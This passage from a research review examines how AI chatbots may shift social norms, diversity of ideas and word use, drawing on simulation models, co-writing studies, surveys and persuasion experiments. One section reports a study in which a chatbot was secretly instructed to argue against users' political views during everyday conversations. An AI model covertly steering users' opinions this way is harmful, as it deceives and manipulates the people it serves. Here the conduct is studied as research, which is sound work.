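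Axelrod's agents ignore people who are unlike them, but real groups sometimes try to be different. *Coexistence of Social Norms based on In- and Out-group Interactions* (Fent, Groeber and Schweitzer, 2007) represents behaviour as a number from 0 to 1. People lose by differing from their friends, gain by differing from their opponents, and are reluctant to change. Suppose someone at 0.5 has two friends at 0.6 and one opponent at 0.4. If they give their own past behaviour the same weight as each other person's, their best choice is 0.65, which is further from the opponent than their friends are. Depending on who is linked to whom, the population can settle on one norm, two opposing norms or many.

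This model contains no AI, but it suggests another way a chatbot could preserve variety. If some people saw AI-written notes as typical of a group they dislike, they could become more committed to writing their own as a chatbot made such notes more common.

### Losing rare views because common ones are cheaper

In Axelrod's model, variants disappear because people copy their neighbours. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes how variants might disappear because AI makes common views easier to find than rare ones.

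Peterson represents knowledge as a bell-shaped range of views, with common ones in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In each round, 25 people decide whether to look for a new view. They can pay full price for a random view from the whole range, or a discounted price for one from an AI model that leaves out the edges. Public knowledge is an estimate of the range based on the 100 most recent views, and each person's reward depends on how much their view improves this estimate.

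The reward partly counteracts collapse. When most people rely on AI, the picture lacks rare views, so finding one brings a larger reward. But people can't know a view's value in advance, so they estimate it from the rewards of earlier rounds and may keep choosing AI long after looking for rare views has become the better choice.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the true range on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 with no discount on AI, 0.22 with a 20% discount and 0.40 with a 50% discount. Peterson reports that public knowledge was 2.3 times further from the truth with the 20% discount and 3.2 times further with the 50% discount, but the published gaps imply a ratio above four for the 50% discount.

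These figures depend on the severe assumption that AI omits many ordinary views. By default, the modeled AI omits every view more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is more than 40% of all views. When it omitted only very unusual views, those more than two standard deviations from the average, the effect was minimal.

Rare views also survived better when the discount was small or people quickly updated their estimates of what such views were worth. Fast learning could make up for a large discount. What new generations took for granted also mattered. In the default version, a new generation arrives every ten rounds and treats the existing public picture as the full range of views. The AI model's limits narrow along with that picture, so each generation starts with a narrower range than the one before. Without this turnover, the population lost some views outside the AI model's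 limits, but the loss did not get worse over time. Whether generations changed every three rounds or every 20 made little difference.

Slow learning seems more realistic for social norms, since people rarely hear that they got a custom wrong. The model also treats the range of views as fixed, but a custom can disappear if nobody practises it.

Peterson gives an example of AI leaving out something that isn't rare. When asked 100 times each to list twenty languages, the small models Phi-2 and Llama 2 13B mentioned Italian 508 times and a sign language once. About 72 million people use sign languages, slightly more than speak Italian. The models may well have been able to describe sign languages, but a user would have had to think to ask.

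*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* also uses the term "knowledge collapse", but for a process described earlier, in which people who rely on AI add too little to public knowledge. Peterson worries instead that they add too narrow a range. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* argues that the later model's assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge itself is increasingly hard to sustain. An AI model would still have to learn norms from people, though.

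### Variety within groups and between them

A population's total diversity can hide what is happening inside its groups. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, separate the two with a formula. If a share x of people use AI, the average difference between two randomly chosen pieces of work is

D(x) = (1 − x)² D_H + x² D_A + 2x(1 − x) D_HA

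D_H is the average difference between two pieces made without AI, D_A between two made with AI, and D_HA between one of each.

Suppose these values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, so that AI users produce similar work that is unlike everyone else's. Total diversity is 0.50 when nobody uses AI, 0.56 when a quarter of people do, 0.53 when half do, and 0.20 when everyone does. Between zero and one half, the average variety within the two groups drops from 0.50 to 0.35, but the difference between the groups more than offsets this drop. The same effect may explain the tangram groups' low agreement at intermediate shares of agents.

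Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and imaginative scientific hypotheses, such as reasons why the stars might be disappearing one by one. They took 50 pieces for each task and way of working, then mixed them in varying proportions to simulate different levels of AI adoption. When people used a single AI model, diversity generally fell as adoption rose, and it fell fastest if they simply copied the output. Using AI also tended to raise the quality ratings, which gives individuals a reason to adopt it even if everyone's work becomes more alike.

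People who took ideas from the AI model but wrote the final text themselves largely avoided the loss. When everyone used AI this way, their hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and their stories were only slightly less varied. Using five AI models with various assigned personas also increased diversity in most conditions. In several of these conditions, diversity was highest when only some people used AI, as in the numerical example. The researchers mixed finished pieces, so these results leave out any influence that AI users and non-users would have on one another.

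### Stories passed around a network

Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) included that influence in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*. Participants were placed on a five-by-five grid, where they chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it for the next participants, over 25 rounds. Every network began with the same story, in which John can't find his key and then hears his cat playing with it behind the door.

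One network was all human, one consisted of GPT-4o agents and one was mixed. The study describes the mixed network as half human and half AI, but its totals imply 254 people and 371 AI contributions. The totals also match a single network per condition, so differences between conditions could partly reflect chance events in one network.

| Network | Average diversity | Change from start to end | Average creativity rating, out of 5 |
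|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 0.82 | Not reported | 2.5 |
| All AI | 0.88 | −0.03 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 0.86 | +0.10 | 2.3 |

The AI network began with the most diverse stories, but its agents gradually converged on themes such as the cosmos. The mixed network started at about the same level of diversity as the human one and ended with the most diverse stories of the three. The AI agents quickly abandoned the original plot, whereas people tended to keep elements of it such as John, the cat and the keys. Shiiku and colleagues attribute the mixed network's final diversity to a balance between novelty and continuity.

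The diversity score compares the words in all the stories, so it can't show whether human and AI contributions each became more varied. A network in which people kept writing about keys and agents about galaxies would score highly even if each side repeated itself. A map of the stories' meanings provides some evidence against a complete split, because it placed people's contributions to the mixed network between the all-human and all-AI stories. People's stories therefore seem to have become more like the agents' while total diversity was rising, but the published scores don't establish whether the gap between them narrowed.

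### One person in an AI writing chain

The order in which people and AI contribute matters, as well as how many of each there are. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divided story writing into a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. Each contributor saw the previous one's work. The study covered 427 versions of stories, with 333 human participants and GPT-4 Turbo, an old model.

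Diversity here means how much stories written from the same prompt differed between chains. All-human chains scored 0.53 and all-AI chains 0.19, but raters found the AI stories more creative (5.1 versus 4.35 out of 7). Li and colleagues then gave people a single role in an otherwise automated chain.

| Human role | People per chain | Diversity of final stories | Change in diversity from first draft to final version |
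|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Drafting | 1 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Reviewing | 2 | 0.21 | Slight rise |
| Revising | 2 | 0.40 | +0.23 |

Human reviewers added almost no diversity because the AI revisers used little of their advice. Human revisers added the most, and their changes came last, so no AI model could undo them, but their stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four roles (4.5). Human planners kept the rating close to that of all-AI chains and preserved nearly as much diversity as human revisers. This comparison slightly favours revising, since two people revised each story and only one planned it.

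A human plan lasted because the AI models tended to keep the plot they received. In all-AI chains, 44% of the coded changes were paraphrases, while people more often removed or transformed parts of the story. In the route-finding experiment described earlier, by contrast, people soon lost what a machine had contributed. An AI model that preserves what it receives can carry a person's idea further than other people would, though Li and colleagues followed such ideas through only a few stages.

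Human revisers changed each story a good deal, yet stories in different human chains became more alike, with diversity between chains falling by 0.11 from the draft to the final version. One reviser turned a draft about a young man asleep on a bench, which had strayed far from the prompt, into a story about an AI system becoming conscious, which fitted the prompt much better. AI revisers changed each story much less, but diversity between their chains rose slightly, by 0.02. Li and colleagues think this rise came largely from different wording, because the plots hardly changed.

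## Data for setting the models' parameters

Most of the models so far use assumed parameter values, and modest changes in those values can reverse the outcome. In the conformist model, a new norm that an AI model always recommends stalls at 11.5% of the population if people follow the AI 10% of the time, but takes over if they follow it 20% of the time. Calibration means setting such values from measurements. Researchers have reasonable data on how often people use AI and how much a conversation can change their views. They know much less about how long the change lasts, and very little about how strongly people conform outside the laboratory.

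| Quantity | Role in the models | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| How often people consult AI about a behaviour | Part of the AI's weight, m | Conversation logs, diaries, surveys |
| How far one exchange moves them | The other part of m, and people's trust in AI | Experiments that assign conversations at random |
| How long the effect lasts | Whether repeated exchanges add up | The same questions again weeks or months later |
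| How strongly people conform | The exponent a, or adoption thresholds | Choices made after seeing randomly chosen shares of adopters |
| How concentrated the AI's output is | The share b of answers that favour a variant | The same question put to the AI model many times |
| How often developers retrain it, and on what | Whether b follows the population | The same test on every release, plus developers' records |

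### How often people consult AI

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used an LLM in the past week in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 73% follow the LLM's recommendations at least sometimes. Among all adults, 43% used ChatGPT, 38% used Gemini, and about four in ten used more than one chatbot, so the single common source that many models assume is a few overlapping sources in practice.

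These figures do not measure m, the share of decisions about a particular behaviour that follow AI advice. If a quarter of weekly users asked a chatbot about a condolence note and half of those followed its suggestion, m would be 0.65 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 8%. That is below the critical weight of 17% at a = 2, which m would exceed only if more than half of weekly users asked. The estimate depends as much on each of the two assumed fractions as on the measured 0.65.

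Individual topics come up rarely in conversation logs. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 0.3% of conversations on a chatbot platform built for the experiment concerned immigration and 0.04% concerned abortion. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss immigration about once every 33 weeks. Everyday questions about money and work were more common, at 4.5%.

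People who ask AI for personal advice may take it seriously. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports a UK poll in which more than half of those who had asked AI for such advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. But people who expect little from a chatbot are less likely to ask it, so the poll probably overstates the weight the whole population would give its advice.

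### Open and covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters in three US states and had them use the platform for four weeks to get used to the chatbot. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

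| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words on the subject, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The 1-point figure has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true value could easily be zero. The 0.034 on the full attitude index is only just distinguishable from zero.

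This is partly because the covert arguments were rare. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. That was even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, because only a third of the group had met an argument in the first five weeks. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, since people whose earlier conversations suggested many openings had 2.4 times as many conversations containing an argument as those with few, and their views shifted no more. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to be a weak argument, even when repeated often.

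Pushing harder would drive some users away. Even with this restrained instruction, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A model that lets a developer raise the AI's influence without losing users therefore overstates how much influence the developer can have.

Neither condition matches how people usually learn about norms from AI. Someone who asks a chatbot whether an AI-written note is acceptable has chosen the subject, as in the open conversation, but the chatbot has not usually been told to change that person's mind. An experiment on norms would need a condition in which people raise the question themselves and the chatbot only answers it.

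The effect of an open conversation also varies a lot. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes US trials in which a six-minute chat moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. On the same kind of scale, the open conversation about basic income moved people by about 12 points, probably because fewer people had firm views on it. The effect also depends on the AI model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

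### Why single sessions mislead a long-run model

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes under enforced exposure. If a modeller treated the 21 points as the chance that one conversation wins a person over, and assumed one conversation a week, 38% of people would have changed sides after two weeks and 85% after eight. But the covert group averaged between two and three conversations that mentioned basic income, depending on which side the chatbot argued, and support moved by 1 point.

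The 21 points also come from answers people gave immediately after the conversation. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had participants discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Their attitudes were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable than those of a comparison group, and 0.101 three weeks later. If the effect fades at a steady rate, half of it is gone after about four weeks. The combined effect of weekly conversations would then level off at about six times the effect of one, while the effects of conversations three months apart would barely accumulate. The three-week estimate is so imprecise that the effect might not have faded at all, or might have nearly vanished. For a long-run model, a better estimate of how fast the effect fades would be more useful than another estimate of its size on the first day.

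The strength of influence may also depend on whether it weakens or reinforces a belief. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but AI that argued for their existing views did not make them more confident. Most of the models in the earlier sections give both kinds of influence the same weight.

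How much a small effect matters depends on how people copy one another. Suppose the covert shift of 1 point is real and repeats every eight weeks. If people otherwise copy at random, the favoured variant rises from 0% to 48% in ten years, because random copying preserves each small gain. If they conform with a = 2, it stays at about 1%, because conformity reverses nearly all of each gain. Velez and colleagues assigned individuals who mostly did not know one another, so their experiment measures the shift itself but not the effect of copying.

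### Chatbot words in human speech

Word choice is one of the few areas where researchers have traced an AI model's preference from its output into what people do without it. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines words that ChatGPT uses much more than people do, such as "delve". It uses podcasts because people talking off the cuff, unlike writers, can't paste in a chatbot's words. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found such words also becoming more common in conference talks, but speakers often script those.

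In a version extended to April 2026, Yakura and colleagues used 824,634 episodes that a classifier had judged to be spontaneous conversation. ChatGPT was released to everyone at once in November 2022, so there was no unexposed group to compare with. For each word of interest, they instead built a synthetic control, a mixture of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, chosen so that its use over time matched that of the word before the release. They then used the mixture to estimate how the word's use would have changed without ChatGPT.

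In months 13 to 18 after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared 44% more often in science and technology podcasts than the control predicted. The increase was about 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, though the education figure could be chance. Use of the word rose slightly in a general sample, though this rise is uncertain, and fell slightly in sports podcasts. Among the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 increased, 13 of them clearly. Repeating the analysis with earlier, false release dates showed no effect, which counts against the idea that ChatGPT had merely picked up words that were already becoming more common.

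Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22 million words of podcast speech from before and after 2022. Words associated with AI became about 23% more frequent on average, while the frequency of their synonyms hardly changed. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the figure from Yakura and colleagues, but the word is so rare that this increase was not statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change.

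Yakura and colleagues tested the cause directly by having 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

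The laboratory effect is far larger than the one in the podcasts. In the speech that Anderson and colleagues collected, "delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. As with basic income, an effect measured minutes after one session is weak evidence of the share of a population's choices that AI determines.

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, and by 2026 it was 15% below the control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. In the copying models, a variant that an AI model stops promoting can fall back to where it started, but it cannot fall below that without a push in the other direction. That push could have come from newer versions of ChatGPT, which use the word less than people do, or from speakers avoiding it because the press has made it a sign of AI writing. Both changes came at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the timing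 which was responsible. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their controls. If avoidance is the reason for the fall in "delve", models of AI and norms need a term for it, like the one for opponents in the model by Fent and colleagues.

This episode also provides a rare measurement of retraining. GPT-3.5 dominated the consumer market for about 18 months, long enough to treat it as a frozen model. To measure a version's preferences, Yakura and colleagues asked it to edit a fixed collection of human texts and compared word frequencies before and after the edits. Anyone can repeat this test on each new release to track b over time, but separating the effect of new human text from that of the developer's own corrections requires the developer's records.

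### Writing suggestions and concentrated output

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) measured how concentrated output affects people from different cultures. They asked 60 Indian and 58 American participants to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. About half saw suggested continuations from GPT-4o as they typed.

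GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. In the models' terms, b for Christmas was 1 at that point, and the entropy of the first festival suggestions was zero. Users could change the suggestion by typing a few letters of what they meant, so b depends on the user's input as well as on the AI model.

In an average task, Indian participants accepted 25% of the AI's suggestions and Americans accepted 19%. Average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. To see which group's writing had changed, Agarwal and colleagues compared essays one group wrote with AI to essays the other wrote without it. Suggestions brought Indian essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American ones, and American essays 0.12 closer to unaided Indian ones. For the leave request, which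 contains few obvious cultural references, a program trained to tell the two nationalities apart was right 83% of the time when participants wrote without suggestions and 60% when they wrote with them.

The change in style is better established than any change in preference. Indian participants named sushi as a favourite food in three essays written with AI and in none written without it. The share for Christmas barely changed, from 3 of 24 essays to 5 of 36. The significance tests on similarity also treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although the essays come from 118 people.

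About half the text in the Indian participants' essays came from the suggestions, so the essays became more alike partly because GPT-4o wrote much of the text in both groups' essays. The important question for a model of norms is whether these participants would write differently the next day without help, which the study did not test. A later unaided task, like the one in the mug-and-cup experiment, would test this.

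### Surveys that track a norm

YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that the share of Americans who never write with AI fell from 60% to 51% in about a year, while the share who do so at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. Extending this trend gives only a rough forecast. On a standard S-shaped curve, weekly use would take about 11 years to go from 10% to 90% of the population, but if each of the two weekly-use figures is off by one percentage point, it could take anywhere from 8 to 18 years.

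Approval is a separate quantity, and the evidence on it is patchier. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey, asked about AI's involvement in seven kinds of work. Reactions leaned negative for all seven, but many people gave no opinion, as we would expect while a norm is still forming. The survey would make a useful baseline if Pew repeats it. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found neutral or positive reactions in 38.6% of responses, mostly where AI had contributed less than half the text and the writing was not personal. Modelers therefore have to track approval of AI writing separately for each kind of message.

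People's behaviour can also differ from what they approve of. *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* (Cawley, 2026) reports that these adults would not disclose it, even though they believe others should. In ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), the consumer researcher Danielle Hass says that people who had used AI before felt just as guilty about using it for personal messages as people who hadn't. If that holds up, experience alone does not weaken the norm, and a model in which approval automatically rises with use would be wrong.

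A survey that tracked the norm itself would ask the same people every few months whether they send AI-written personal messages, whether they disapprove of them, and what share of others they think disapproves. The figures above cover only the first two questions. Without the third answer, researchers can't tell a real norm from pluralistic ignorance, or set the starting beliefs in a model where AI repeats a shared mistake back to its users.

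### What an S-shaped curve can prove

Ye and Zino note that the share of people who follow a new norm typically rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, forming an S-shaped curve. Conformist copying can produce this curve, but so can processes without conformity.

Two towns can have nearly identical adoption curves for different reasons. In the first, people copy each other at random, except that AI-written notes are somewhat more attractive, so the odds of using them grow 2.3-fold every year. In the second, people ignore each other, and each person starts using AI once the software is good enough for them. Their start dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. If both towns reach 50% adoption on the same day, their curves never differ by more than about 1.2 percentage points. No ordinary poll could distinguish the towns, but a campaign to persuade early adopters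 would spread to other people only in the first town.

A more direct test plots the chance that someone adopts a variant against its current share of the population. Random copying gives a straight line, while conformity gives an S-shaped curve that is below the line when the variant is rare and above it when the variant is common. Alberto Acerbi, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues showed in 2016 that this curve can also appear without conformity. Paul Smaldino, Lucy Aplin and Damien Farine criticised their simulations, and Acerbi and van Leeuwen replied in *Bugs and features* (2017).

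One of the disputed cases involves groups with different preferences. Suppose half the groups prefer A and half prefer B, and people copy at random 80% of the time and otherwise follow their group's preference. Most groups where A has an 80% share prefer A, and their members adopt it with probability 0.8 × 80% + 20% = 84%. Most groups where A has a 20% share prefer B, and their members adopt A with probability 0.8 × 20% = 16%. A researcher who pools all the groups sees common variants gaining and rare ones losing, and would estimate a at about 1.2 when its true value is 1.

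That error would greatly change the predicted effect of AI. At a = 1.2, an AI model has to supply about 5% of people's choices to overturn a norm, whereas at a = 1, any steady influence from the AI eventually brings the population to the AI's mix of answers.

Smaldino and colleagues objected that the false S depends on pooling groups and on starting each one with a random mixture of variants. Acerbi and van Leeuwen accepted this, but replied that real studies do pool groups, including a well-known one on wild birds. The dispute over two other cases was similar. The false S can appear when individuals copy only a small subgroup, such as the dominant animals, but only in fairly small populations. It can also appear when researchers count every past act, but disappears when they count only recent ones. Both sides agree that the artefact exists, but disagree about how often real data meet the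 conditions for it.

AI makes those conditions more likely. If one firm's staff use a chatbot that favours A and another firm's staff use one that favours B, pooling the two firms' data produces the same false S. A common source can also look like influence between individuals. When a phone update adds a button for drafting messages, two friends may both start sending AI-written notes that month without noticing that the other has done so. The changes in the WildChat data at model updates can be doubted for a similar reason.

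### Designs that separate the causes

A staggered release would help separate the drafting button's effect from that of the common cause. If a company gave the button to some regions six months before others, researchers could see what happens without it in the later regions and would not have to construct a comparison from unrelated words. The order would have to be random, or at least unrelated to existing trends. Companies often release first where they expect the most enthusiasm, which would bias the comparison.

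Randomised access does the same for individuals. *Tailored to you* randomly assigned 992 people to use a chatbot for five days, either with or without personal information about them. People with personalised chatbots came to differ from the control group in their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. Since everyone used a chatbot, the comparison isolates the effect of personalisation, not of AI use. But the trial also measured attitudes to norms about dealing with AI, which shows that researchers can treat a norm as an outcome in a randomised experiment.

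To measure copying as well, researchers would have to vary how many people in each group get access. They could choose by lottery which offices get a drafting tool for a few members and which get it for most, then observe the colleagues who don't have it. If those colleagues don't change how they write, people are not copying each other. If they change in proportion to the number of users around them, copying is random. If they change more than in proportion once users are a majority, copying is conformist. The offices' own preferences cannot explain the pattern because the lottery determines how many members get the tool.

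Network experiments go further by controlling exactly what each person sees. Researchers can trace the conformity curve by telling participants, in random order, that 20%, 50% or 80% of others have adopted a variant. Random copiers (a = 1) would adopt it 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and conformists with a = 2 about 6%, 50% and 94%. Weak conformity is harder to detect, since distinguishing a = 1.2 from a = 1 at the 80% point would require roughly 750 independent choices, and more choices if participants influence one another. The choice experiments on thresholds and the human tipping experiments described earlier are close to this design, but they used hypothetical decisions or neutral names.

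### LLM agents in place of people

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so many researchers simulate the people with LLMs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *SOCIOVERSE2*, using a platform that bases its simulated people on real population data and gives them information about current events. They report that it reproduces classic agent-based models and estimates economic indices, such as consumer confidence, for dates after the LLM's training data ends. The second test is more convincing because the LLM cannot have memorised the answers. But a simulation can produce the right total from the wrong individual rules, just as the two towns had the same curve, so a platform that predicts consumer confidence well might still be unreliable about how people would respond to a new norm.

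Direct comparisons show that LLM groups coordinate differently from human groups. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) used a game in which each player submits a number and the group's numbers must add up to a hidden total. Players cannot communicate and learn only how far off the group was. The researchers matched 18 sessions of LLM agents, with 2 to 17 players each, to earlier human sessions.

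When the total was 100 too high, people together lowered it by about 77 on average, while LLM agents lowered it by about 139. So people approached the target from one side, while LLM groups overshot it and had to turn back. In the larger groups, 19% of human players kept the same number for a whole game and let others adjust, which no LLM agent did. People also got faster from game to game, but the LLM groups mostly did not. Despite these differences, DeepSeek-V3 agents that reasoned step by step needed slightly fewer rounds than people in medium-sized groups (8.1 versus 8.7). Newer models may behave differently, because none of these models is current and Maini and colleagues further trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its number more often.

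A population keeps its conventions longer when some people don't react to every change, so a simulation that leaves these people out could make an established norm look too easy to overturn.

LLM agents may also behave as if they had a norm without having one. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had 12 agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds. After each round, they asked every agent what others typically give and what one ought to give. The agents came to agree on both, but they agreed more closely on what others typically give than on what one ought to give.

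They then tested whether agents acted on these expectations. When a Mistral-7B agent had given one token less than it considered right, its next contribution rose by about 0.66 tokens, compared with 0.01 for GPT-4o-mini. In a quarter of cases, GPT-4o-mini agents gave no answer about what one ought to give, which may partly explain the smaller increase. Still, two populations could contribute equally while only one responded to what its members thought proper. They would probably react differently to a change in approval, and a model of social norms is supposed to predict such reactions.

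Asking agents about their expectations also raised their contributions, by between 0.6 and 1.4 tokens out of 10 in all four LLMs tested, because the prompt for each decision included the agent's earlier answers. Leaving those answers out of the prompts would avoid this. Researchers cannot make people forget that they answered, so a survey on norms should ask some participants only at the end.

LLM agents remain useful for representing the AI in a model, since the AI being modelled is itself an LLM, provided that researchers test the versions and instructions actually in use. Researchers can also use simulated populations to check a method of analysis before recruiting participants. For example, they can program agents to copy each other at random, give half the groups a different chatbot, and see whether the planned analysis wrongly reports conformity.
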